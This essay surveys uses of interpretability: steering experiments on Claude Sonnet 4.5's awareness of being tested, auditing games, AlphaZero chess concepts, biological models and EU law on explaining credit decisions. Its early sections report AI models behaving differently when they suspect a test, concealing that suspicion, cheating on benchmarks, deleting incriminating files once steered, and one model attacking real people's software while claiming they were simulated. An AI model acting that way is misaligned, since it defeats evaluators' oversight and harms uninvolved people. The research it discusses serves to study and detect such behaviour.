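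They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Before choosing a next word, a language model computes a score for every possible word, called a logit. The researchers replaced the new model's logits with

amplified = new + α (new − old)

where α sets how far to exaggerate. With α at 0 this is Sonnet 4.5, and with α at −1 it is Sonnet 4. With α at 1, remarks about being tested became more frequent and often came earlier in the answer. In one case the amplified model described the scenario as designed to apply pressure, while Sonnet 4.5 had made no such remark. This is a method of discovery in the auditor's sense, since nobody has to specify beforehand which difference to amplify. But Sonnet 4.5 had already been writing about tests in plain English, so the hypothesis had come from reading its answers.

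### A vector from two sentences

What remained was to find out whether the awareness affected the model's behaviour. For this the researchers needed to suppress it, and they made some of their steering vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." They ran each sentence through the model, took the activations at the last token, and subtracted:

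v = h(fictional) − h(real)

The sentences differ by a word, so most of what their activations have in common cancels out, and v should mainly represent the difference between fiction and reality. Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations at every token pushes the model towards treating its situation as real. Other pairs contrasted a hypothetical situation with a current one, or an assistant being tested with one having a conversation.

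Four vectors came from such pairs and ten from sparse-autoencoder features, including "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers set the strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest effect that left the answers coherent, and discarded any garbled answers. As controls, they steered the model with ten randomly chosen features.

| Sonnet 4.5 on the 100 situations | Answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions |
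|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Over 80% | 0% |
| Pushed away from test awareness (14 vectors) | Significantly fewer with every vector | 0–5% with most vectors, 8–9% at most |
| Pushed along a random feature (10 vectors) | A smaller reduction | 0% |

The unchanged model refused to delete the incriminating files. After the researchers subtracted the vector that distinguishes testing from conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The original refusal had not mentioned a test, so this is some evidence that awareness of being tested can influence an answer without appearing in it.

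### What else the vectors may have changed

The random features tested whether any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. None of the thousand answers given under them contained a misaligned action, so disturbances of that size probably don't cause misbehavior by themselves. However, the researchers matched the lengths of the random features only to those of the ten vectors from the sparse autoencoder. The control is weaker for the vectors from sentence pairs, which had different lengths, and one of these led to the deleted files.

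Random features also can't rule out that a vector combines two things. If v contains a part that represents tests and another that represents caution or ethics, subtracting v removes both, and the model might misbehave because it has become less cautious. Anthropic accepts this possibility but considers it less likely, because the sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour. That reply is reasonable but perhaps not sufficient, because the 100 situations closely resembled some that the company had used in training. A model trained to refuse in hundreds of artificial-looking scenarios could easily have learned to link artificiality with refusal, and then even a vector made from neutral sentences would include some of that link.

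Another possible explanation is that steering damaged the model's reasoning. When an unsteered model misbehaves in such tests, it usually reasons about the action first, but the steered model deleted the files without discussion. Steering may have made it carry out every obvious action in the scenario without thinking. This doesn't fit all the examples. In another test, a model steered with the "fake or suspicious content" feature wrote that using certain data would violate company policy and used the data anyway.

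One way to avoid these doubts is to study the model without steering. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from an earlier copy, which still misbehaved occasionally, and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining answers, the activity of the suspicion-related features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the features have something to do with the model's ordinary behaviour.

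The effect also varied between tests. On 50 prompts that offered a chance to sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested every time, and steering led to misaligned actions in only one or a few of them. On a test about financial crime, it mentioned being tested in 10 per cent of answers and never misbehaved, steered or not. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains part of the improvement over earlier models but not all of it, since even the worst steered result, 8 to 9 per cent, stayed below Sonnet 4's 11 per cent. That is weak evidence, because the difference is only two or three situations in a hundred. The 8 to 9 per cent is also the highest of 14 results, so it does not predict how often the model misbehaves in use.

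A company that uses a probe to block attacks doesn't need to know what the probe detects, as long as it catches attacks. In this audit, the conclusion depends on what the vector v represents. If v represents caution rather than awareness of being tested, the experiment shows only that a less cautious model behaves worse, which is unsurprising. The auditors already had a hypothesis, so they needed less from their interpretation than someone searching for an unknown objective, but they still needed to label the vector correctly.

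### How often current models suspect a test

Models have become better at recognising tests since then. If a model suspected a test nearly every time, discarding the affected answers would leave almost nothing to analyse. More generally, AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

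A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum post by cheema, discusses an estimate of how often the suspicion affects what a model does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's audits, and a judge scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The judge found this in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figure does not show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

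Models also vary in how often they disclose that they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from a policy think tank, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's activations and permission to steer it, since a deceptive model that recognises a test could look harmless until its release.

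Most of this work assumes that awareness of being tested makes a model look better than it is. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found that six models all handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

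Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation substantially raised or lowered that rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. If this holds more generally, a vector that separates tests from conversations may capture the wrong property, and auditors would need a vector for what the model believes the test is measuring.

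A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) can be read the same way. It added one line telling the model that its environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. In the one environment reported, the line cut the share of runs with cheating from 34 to 7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The line reveals both that the model is being tested and what the test is for, so the experiment can't show which of the two Fable 5.2 responded to. Peralice calls the result very tentative.

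### Objectives nobody planted

The auditing games are easier than real audits in several ways. The agent in AuditBench knows that there is a planted behaviour to find. The behaviour fits in one sentence, so a judge can tell whether a guess is right. The behaviour also comes from brief extra training on a single theme. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder et al., who found that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An AI agent could infer the subject of the training data considerably better by comparing activations before and after training than by prompting the model. An objective that emerged gradually over months of varied training may not leave such a small, readable change, and there may be no copy of the model without the objective to compare it with.

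AuditBench shows that results can transfer badly even when the planted behaviours are the same. One tool found most of the behaviours planted by training on documents, but fewer than a third of those planted by training on chats. Nobody knows which kind of training an accidental objective would resemble more, if either, so success on planted objectives is weak evidence that a tool will find natural ones. Failure is more informative, because a tool that can't find a simple behaviour in a model trained to have it is unlikely to do better on a harder case.

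Planted models may be more useful for checking steering. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation. The researcher then knows how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and can see whether subtracting a vector restores that behaviour. This check was impossible for Sonnet 4.5. The same doubt applies, however, because awareness that researchers train into a model may be easier to isolate than awareness that develops on its own.

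In July 2026, AISI encountered misbehaviour that nobody had planted. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation, read the model's reasoning and questioned it about what the test allowed. They already had a hypothesis from the incident, so they didn't need a tool to suggest one.

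They also did not find a hidden objective of the kind planted in the games. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

In Anthropic's experiment, pushing Sonnet 4.5 towards treating its situation as real made it behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were not real, so the same push might have prevented harm. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

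## Learning new chess ideas from AlphaZero

Sharkey and colleagues use the term microscope AI for studying a model to learn about its subject matter, rather than about the model itself as an auditor would. A grandmaster might study a chess program to learn about chess, and a biologist may hope to learn about cells from a model trained on cell data. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with DeepMind's chess program in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for chess ideas that people didn't have, then taught them to four of the world's best players.

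AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore continuations before choosing a move. Chess programs have long played better than any human, but players mostly consult them about one position at a time, and an answer such as "bishop to g5" is little help with the next position.

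### Finding a concept vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that each corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, much like a steering vector. To find unfamiliar concepts, they needed positions where good play depends on something subtle. According to Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself from varied openings, and the researchers kept 3,974 positions in which two late versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Both versions played better than the strongest humans.

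For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that its search had rated clearly lower. They then looked for a vector v that

minimises ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

zₜ⁺ is the activation vector after t moves of the preferred continuation, zₜ⁻ is the one at the same depth in a rejected continuation, and T is 5 or 10. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the rejected one at every depth. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most of them at zero. An all-zero vector would satisfy the formula as printed, so the actual computation presumably also requires some margin. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

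In an invented example with only two activations, the preferred line gives (2, 1) and then (3, 1), while the rejected line gives (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The vector (1, 0) passes because the preferred line scores higher at both moves, 2 to 1 and then 3 to 1. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second move, where the rejected line scores higher, 2 to 1.

Schut tested the method on named chess concepts, using puzzles on 14 strategic themes such as open files. At the last layer of the network's main body, the vectors satisfied their conditions on about 92 per cent of the puzzles not used to fit them. Adding a theme's vector to the activations also made AlphaZero better at that theme's puzzles. These results are good evidence of descriptive accuracy, meaning that the method can find directions the network uses, but the test covered only familiar concepts.

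### Why most concepts were no use

A concept can describe AlphaZero correctly and still teach a grandmaster nothing, most obviously because the grandmaster already knows it. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath et al. (2022) found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network, even though it was trained without human games. This is a striking finding about the network, but it doesn't give a world champion any new chess ideas.

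Unfamiliar ideas may be easier to find in deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers may represent unfamiliar ideas instead, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read out.

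Schut and colleagues chose which layers to study by counting independent directions in the network's activations. At the end of the network's main body, 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857 directions, and the same number from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. The positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those from the grandmasters' games, so the researchers interpret the difference as a sign that AlphaZero has concepts humans lack. This evidence is weak because an odd position can add a direction without reflecting any concept.

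They used the same activations to score each concept for novelty. They rebuilt v as well as possible from k directions taken from human games, then from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this was positive for every k that Schut and colleagues tried. Passing shows that v fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but not that no human has had the idea. They accept that most of the elements are familiar and look for novelty in how AlphaZero combines them.

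A concept may also be impossible to teach, for instance because it applies to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether another network could learn it. They collected prototypes, which are further positions where the conditions on v hold. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

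The teaching test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts, and the novelty score eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

In the published examples, students trained on prototypes learned the concept faster than those trained on random positions, and outperformed them even on random positions. The students evidently learned something about good chess in general from the prototypes, and human students could do the same.

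### A bishop move and a pawn

The grandmasters got puzzles made from the prototypes, with AlphaZero's choice as the solution. They never saw a vector or a description of a concept.

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5. If Black advances a pawn to h6 to attack the bishop, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, again with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 rather than h7.

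Whether the pawn is on h6 or h7 matters several moves later. In one line that AlphaZero calculated, White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. Players usually count a queen as 9 points and those two pieces as 6 together, so White gives up material. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, even though White goes on developing pieces instead of attacking at once. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

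The concept is roughly to provoke a small weakness early so that an unusual long-term sacrifice becomes possible. Strong players have always provoked weaknesses, but they rarely give up a queen for a slow advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common.

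After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever", partly because the pawn on h6 would give White's own pawns something to attack. That is a good reason, but the researchers find a different one, the queen sacrifice, most interesting. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

### Before and after the lesson

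All four participants were current or former world champions. Each was given three or four concepts, mostly different from the other players'. The players first spent two hours solving puzzles without help, then had an hour to study AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally spent two hours solving new puzzles for the same concepts. Both tests had four puzzles per concept, assigned at random, and the players weren't told which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct only if the move matched AlphaZero's and the player's written comments didn't give a wrong reason for it.

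| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The article prints 7 of 15 for the fourth player's second test, but the gain of 6 percentage points it reports fits 7 of 16.)

Everyone improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25 to 46 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, scores went up on eight, stayed the same on three and went down on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores can change only by whole puzzles, and with eight rises, three ties and two falls the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. The average is still well above zero. But if each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would have been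 eight or more rises about 5 per cent of the time. The 13 results also came from only four people, so they aren't independent trials. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

A more serious gap is that the study had no control group. The players may have learned to look for strange, computer-like moves in general, and Schut notes that the study didn't test them on any concept they hadn't been taught. She replies that such players already work with chess programs constantly, and that a general improvement would still be welcome. Both points are fair, but improvement from a general habit would not show that anyone had learned the concept behind a particular vector. A second group could have spent the hour studying AlphaZero's calculations for random positions. If that group had improved as much, the vectors would have added nothing to the way grandmasters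 already study.

The scoring may also have hidden some learning. In the second test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. AlphaZero's move is also not always the best one for a person. In one endgame it forced a draw, and a grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", since a human opponent might still have made a mistake.

Other ideas may be beyond people even if a network can learn them. One player found AlphaZero's move in a position about giving up a pawn to gain space, then missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Schut suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. In another position, AlphaZero kept the queens on the board while facing an attack, which was safe only because it had calculated a precise defence. A grandmaster could fully understand that plan and still be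 right to avoid it.

### When the data are not the world

Chess is an unusually safe subject for this kind of research. AlphaZero learned by playing the real game, so errors in what it learned would have made it lose games. A biological model learns from whatever measurements people collected. It can predict them well by relying on a quirk of one laboratory or one group of patients, and someone who interprets the model accurately will then find that quirk.

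The interpretability company Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model built by Prima Mente that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood, and found that its decisions depended mostly on the lengths of the fragments. As a first check of this finding outside the model, researchers trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone, and it distinguished patients from others with an AUC of 0.78. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page, the classifier also works on a separate group of people.

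This is the right kind of test for a diagnostic marker because the simple classifier's success doesn't depend on whether the researchers understood Pleiades correctly. The link is also plausible, since Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that the fragments reflect how cells package their DNA and how they die. But Goodfire describes the work as a pilot study. Fragment lengths might also differ with age, other illnesses or the handling of blood samples, so doctors would need larger studies that rule these out. Even a reliable marker may not be a cause of the disease. The laboratory tests of the inherited heart disease genes that Sanchez and Yu describe are stronger evidence about causes because they involved experiments on the biology itself.

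Biologists would like to use models of single cells to learn which genes control which others, but this can go wrong. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that the models' attention patterns reflect which genes are active together and add no distinctive information about control. It is easy to confuse being active together with control. If gene A switches on both B and C, the activity of B and C rises and falls together, but a drug that blocks B will do nothing to C.

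*From Observation to Insight* (2026) adds that these models don't yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene. It points to a basic limitation here: interpretability research is about "the *model*, not the *world*".

Interpretability work can produce a very large number of candidate discoveries. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) lists, as hypotheses to test, 29,864 links between biological domains that share fewer than three genes in reference databases. These are about 80 per cent of all the links it could annotate. As support, it reports that the model also recovers known biology and that a second model agrees on 1,142 pairs of domains. This agreement is encouraging, but two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Selecting links that are missing from the databases also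 does not separate discoveries from errors, since the databases would contain neither.

*Position* (2026), a paper on genomic models, argues that the field must stop evaluating interpretability methods by anecdote. A few confirmed examples are weak evidence unless researchers also report how many they tried. To test the single-cell links, researchers could draw a random sample, switch off a gene in each and measure what changes in living cells, then do the same for links chosen from co-expression data alone. If the model's links held up more often, interpreting it would have saved biologists some work. A link that held up would be a discovery even if the researchers had misunderstood how the model arrived at it, so for this use descriptive accuracy matters only insofar as it leads to more true hypotheses.

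## Explaining an automated credit decision to the person refused

A person whose loan application a model has rejected needs to know what the model actually did with their data, unlike a biologist looking for hypotheses. Bhatt and colleagues found in their interviews that such people seldom saw any explanation. EU law entitles them to one, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what it must contain.

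### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment of CK's creditworthiness by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

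The company replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. In 2019 an Austrian court found that nobody could understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company still disclosed nothing more, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again.

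The Vienna court then noticed that the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal apparently rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one used to refuse her.

An expert advised the Vienna court that the company should disclose the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the disclosures. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

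### What the Court required

The Court began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use a word for "useful" instead, the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered what the information is for. The GDPR allows people to contest a fully automated decision and give their own point of view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore worked out what is relevant from an audience and its problem, as Murdoch and colleagues do.

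The Court concluded that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complicated its system is. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the company used the data.

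The word "actually" amounts to a requirement of descriptive accuracy. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the real assessment produced its result, including why that result differed from the one CK had seen. Rudin criticises explanations taken from a simpler model that imitates the real one. Such an explanation would presumably fail this test if the simpler model relied on different inputs.

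An explanation must be concise and intelligible as well as accurate, so a company doesn't meet its duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail. The Court didn't forbid companies from including the formula, but most of the expert's list would not have counted as an explanation.

The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the decision to the Vienna court and didn't specify how many such statements a person should get or which ones.

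If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. Austrian law had ruled out access, as a general rule, whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't permit this, because the authority or court has to weigh each case individually. A court that sees the formula can also check whether the company's explanation is true, which CK could hardly have done by herself.

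The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the duty just because its customer made the final choice.

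Regulators have also fined companies that don't explain automated credit refusals. In Hamburg, a financial company had to pay €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications and gave the applicants boilerplate answers, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. The Berlin regulator had earlier fined a bank €300,000 over a similar refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*.

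### A second right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. Under the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

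The National Law Review notes that the right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment. It excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the water supply. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone turned down by a loan officer who consulted a score.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the GDPR would still govern a case like CK's. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" also applies to the AI Act. This is plausible because both laws use the word and have similar purposes, but the Court was interpreting only the GDPR.

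The start date of Article 86 is hard to determine, but on the most natural reading it has applied since August 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

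For now, the right may be of little use to borrowers. The EU postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that its system doesn't yet count as one. The amended Act also applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the rule for older systems as an exemption from the high-risk obligations, but the Act's wording refers to the whole regulation, so the exemption could also cover Article 86. If so, a bank that leaves an old scoring system unchanged might never have to explain its decisions under the AI Act, though it would still have to under the GDPR.

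A third law, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, may matter more to borrowers. It requires member states to let people ask for human intervention and for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" when automated processing plays a part in assessing their creditworthiness, in the text reproduced by Lawplayer. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to *Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a guide for lenders.

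### One refusal explained in three ways

To see what the Court's standard asks for, suppose a bank scores applicants with an invented formula:

score = 50 + 10I − 5D + 2Y − 15M

Here I is monthly income after tax and D is existing debt, both in thousands of euros. Y is the number of years in the current job, and M is the number of missed payments in the past two years. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 40. One applicant earns €2,400 a month, owes €6,000, has been in her job for a year and has one missed payment on record. Her score is

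50 + 24 − 30 + 2 − 15 = 31

and the bank turns her down.

A feature attribution requires a reference applicant to compare her with. Suppose the average applicant earns €2,800, owes €4,000, has been in the job for five years and has missed 0.2 payments, which gives a score of 65. Each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average. For debt, in thousands of euros, this is −5 × (6 − 4) = −10. The four contributions add up to −34, the difference between her score of 31 and the average applicant's 65.

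To give her a counterfactual, the bank can start from the 9 points she is short. If only one input changes and its weight is w, that input has to change by 9/w. For debt, that is 9 / −5 = −1.8, so the bank could write: "If you had owed €4,200 instead of €6,000, we would have approved your loan."

| Input | Her value | Contribution compared with the average applicant | Value that would have been enough by itself |
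|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | −4 | €3,300 |
| Existing debt | €6,000 | −10 | €4,200 |
| Years in current job | 1 | −8 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −12 | 0 |

The formula describes the model exactly, and anyone comfortable with arithmetic can work out the rest of the table from it. It is also short enough that the Court's objection to complex formulas may not apply, at least if the bank explains the letters and fills in the applicant's values. Few people could do much with a formula of a hundred terms, so this favours Rudin's simple models, which let a bank be both accurate and intelligible.

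The attribution meets the requirement that the applicant understand which data the bank used, and it gives her some idea of how the bank used them. But it doesn't show how different the data would have had to be for her to be accepted, and its values depend on what the bank compares her with. If the bank compared her with an imaginary applicant whose inputs are all zero, her income would contribute +24 instead of −4. The bank could therefore truthfully tell her that her income raised her score or that it lowered it, depending on the comparison. An attribution is intelligible to her only if the bank states which comparison it used.

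The sentence about debt is the easiest to understand and the closest to what the Court suggested. By itself it probably falls short, because it omits that the bank also used her income, her time in the job and her payment record. If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, she would have scored 46 and got the loan with a correct record. But the sentence about debt gives her no reason to check her payment record, so she may spend a year paying off €1,800 to qualify for a loan she should already have had.

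The whole table would serve her better than any of the three explanations alone. It is still concise, lists everything the bank used, and shows how much each item mattered.

A linear score also makes counterfactuals safer to interpret. If a debt of €4,200 is low enough, so is one of €4,000. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that such inferences can be wrong for complex models. In its example, a bank advises a rejected applicant to increase her account balance to $14,000. She might well assume that $15,000 would also be enough, but a complex model could approve her at $14,000 and reject her at $15,000.

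### Whether explanations help

User studies give the Court's suggestion only limited support. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judged loan applications with different kinds of AI help. Those who saw counterfactuals understood their explanations less well than those who saw feature-based explanations (p = 0.015). They also understood the information about the AI's output less well than a group that had AI help without counterfactuals (p = 0.039). The groups did not differ in how well they understood the loans themselves. In written comments, eight participants called the feature-based explanations helpful, and six called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

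These participants, though, were assessing applications as a bank would, and one wrote that the explanation helped to check their own evaluation. "She would have got the loan with less debt" is an awkward answer for someone deciding whether to approve the loan, but it may be just what the applicant wants to know. The study gives reason not to assume that counterfactuals are easy to understand, but it is poor evidence about people who have been refused.

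Contesting a decision is also different from understanding it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish the ability to contest a decision from recourse (getting a better result next time) and from the justification of the decision. They examine various ways an automated decision can go wrong and ask which of these errors a counterfactual would help a person detect. They also propose changes to make counterfactuals more suitable for contesting decisions.

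In the invented case, the right counterfactual would expose the false record of a missed payment, but no counterfactual would show whether deducting 15 points for one missed payment is reasonable, or whether the bank based that figure on biased data. BEUC wants explanations to help consumers discover faults of this kind, including a lack of proper human oversight. An applicant can't discover them from statements about her own four inputs, even accurate ones, so she would need to know how the bank built and checked the model.

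### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Every value in the last column of the table is correct, but many combinations of changes would also have got the applicant the loan, such as €1,000 less debt and two more years in her job. Someone has to choose which of these to tell her. If the bank chooses, it can mislead her by omission, picking a true counterfactual that draws attention away from an input it would rather not discuss.

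The usual rule is to report the smallest change that alters the result, but there is no natural way to compare euros with years, or even euros of income with euros of debt. One could divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by €1,000 and debts by €3,000, the changes come to 0.9 for income and 0.6 for debt, so the bank would tell her about her debt. If debts typically varied by only €1,500, the figure for debt would be 1.2 and the bank would tell her about her income instead, even though her application and the bank's formula were the same.

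A change that is small by such a measure may also be absurd in practice. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of advising someone with a high school diploma to get a master's degree to qualify for a loan. In its study, 41 people spent two days choosing between suggested changes in realistic credit scenarios. The paper proposes a two-stage model of how people choose, which combines whether a change is acceptable to them with a weighted measure of how close it is to their current situation. If people do choose this way, the best counterfactual differs from one applicant to the next, and a bank can't find it without asking the applicant.

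*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) goes further by proposing that a rejected applicant see three counterfactuals, then build her own, and try again if the result is no use to her. This takes some of the choice away from the bank, although the software still selects the first three. The paper describes the proposal as preliminary.

Others object that a counterfactual leaves out how to bring the change about. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites an argument by Karimi et al. that counterfactuals tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there, which requires knowing what causes what. The invented applicant shows why this matters. According to the table, an income of €3,300 would be enough. If she finds a new job at that salary, her years in the current job fall to zero and her score is

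50 + 33 − 30 + 0 − 15 = 38

so the bank turns her down again. She would need €3,500. The counterfactual was true of the model, but it wasn't a reliable plan.

These replies are all meant for someone who wants to succeed next time. A person who wants to contest the decision may instead need to know about the inputs nobody can change, because those are often the best grounds for a complaint. If the bank's formula also included age, an explanation limited to practical changes would leave it out, even though "if you had been ten years younger, we would have approved your loan" might be the most important thing the applicant could learn.

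Since the Court bases the right to an explanation mainly on the ability to contest, it would make sense for the explanation to start with every input that could have changed the result by itself, including those the applicant can't change. Practical suggestions could follow for applicants who want them. This works for a model with four inputs, but one with hundreds would need a shorter list. A regulator should then require banks to set their rule for choosing inputs in advance, so that they can't choose whichever true explanation suits them best for each applicant.

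## Whether interpretability should be judged by its uses

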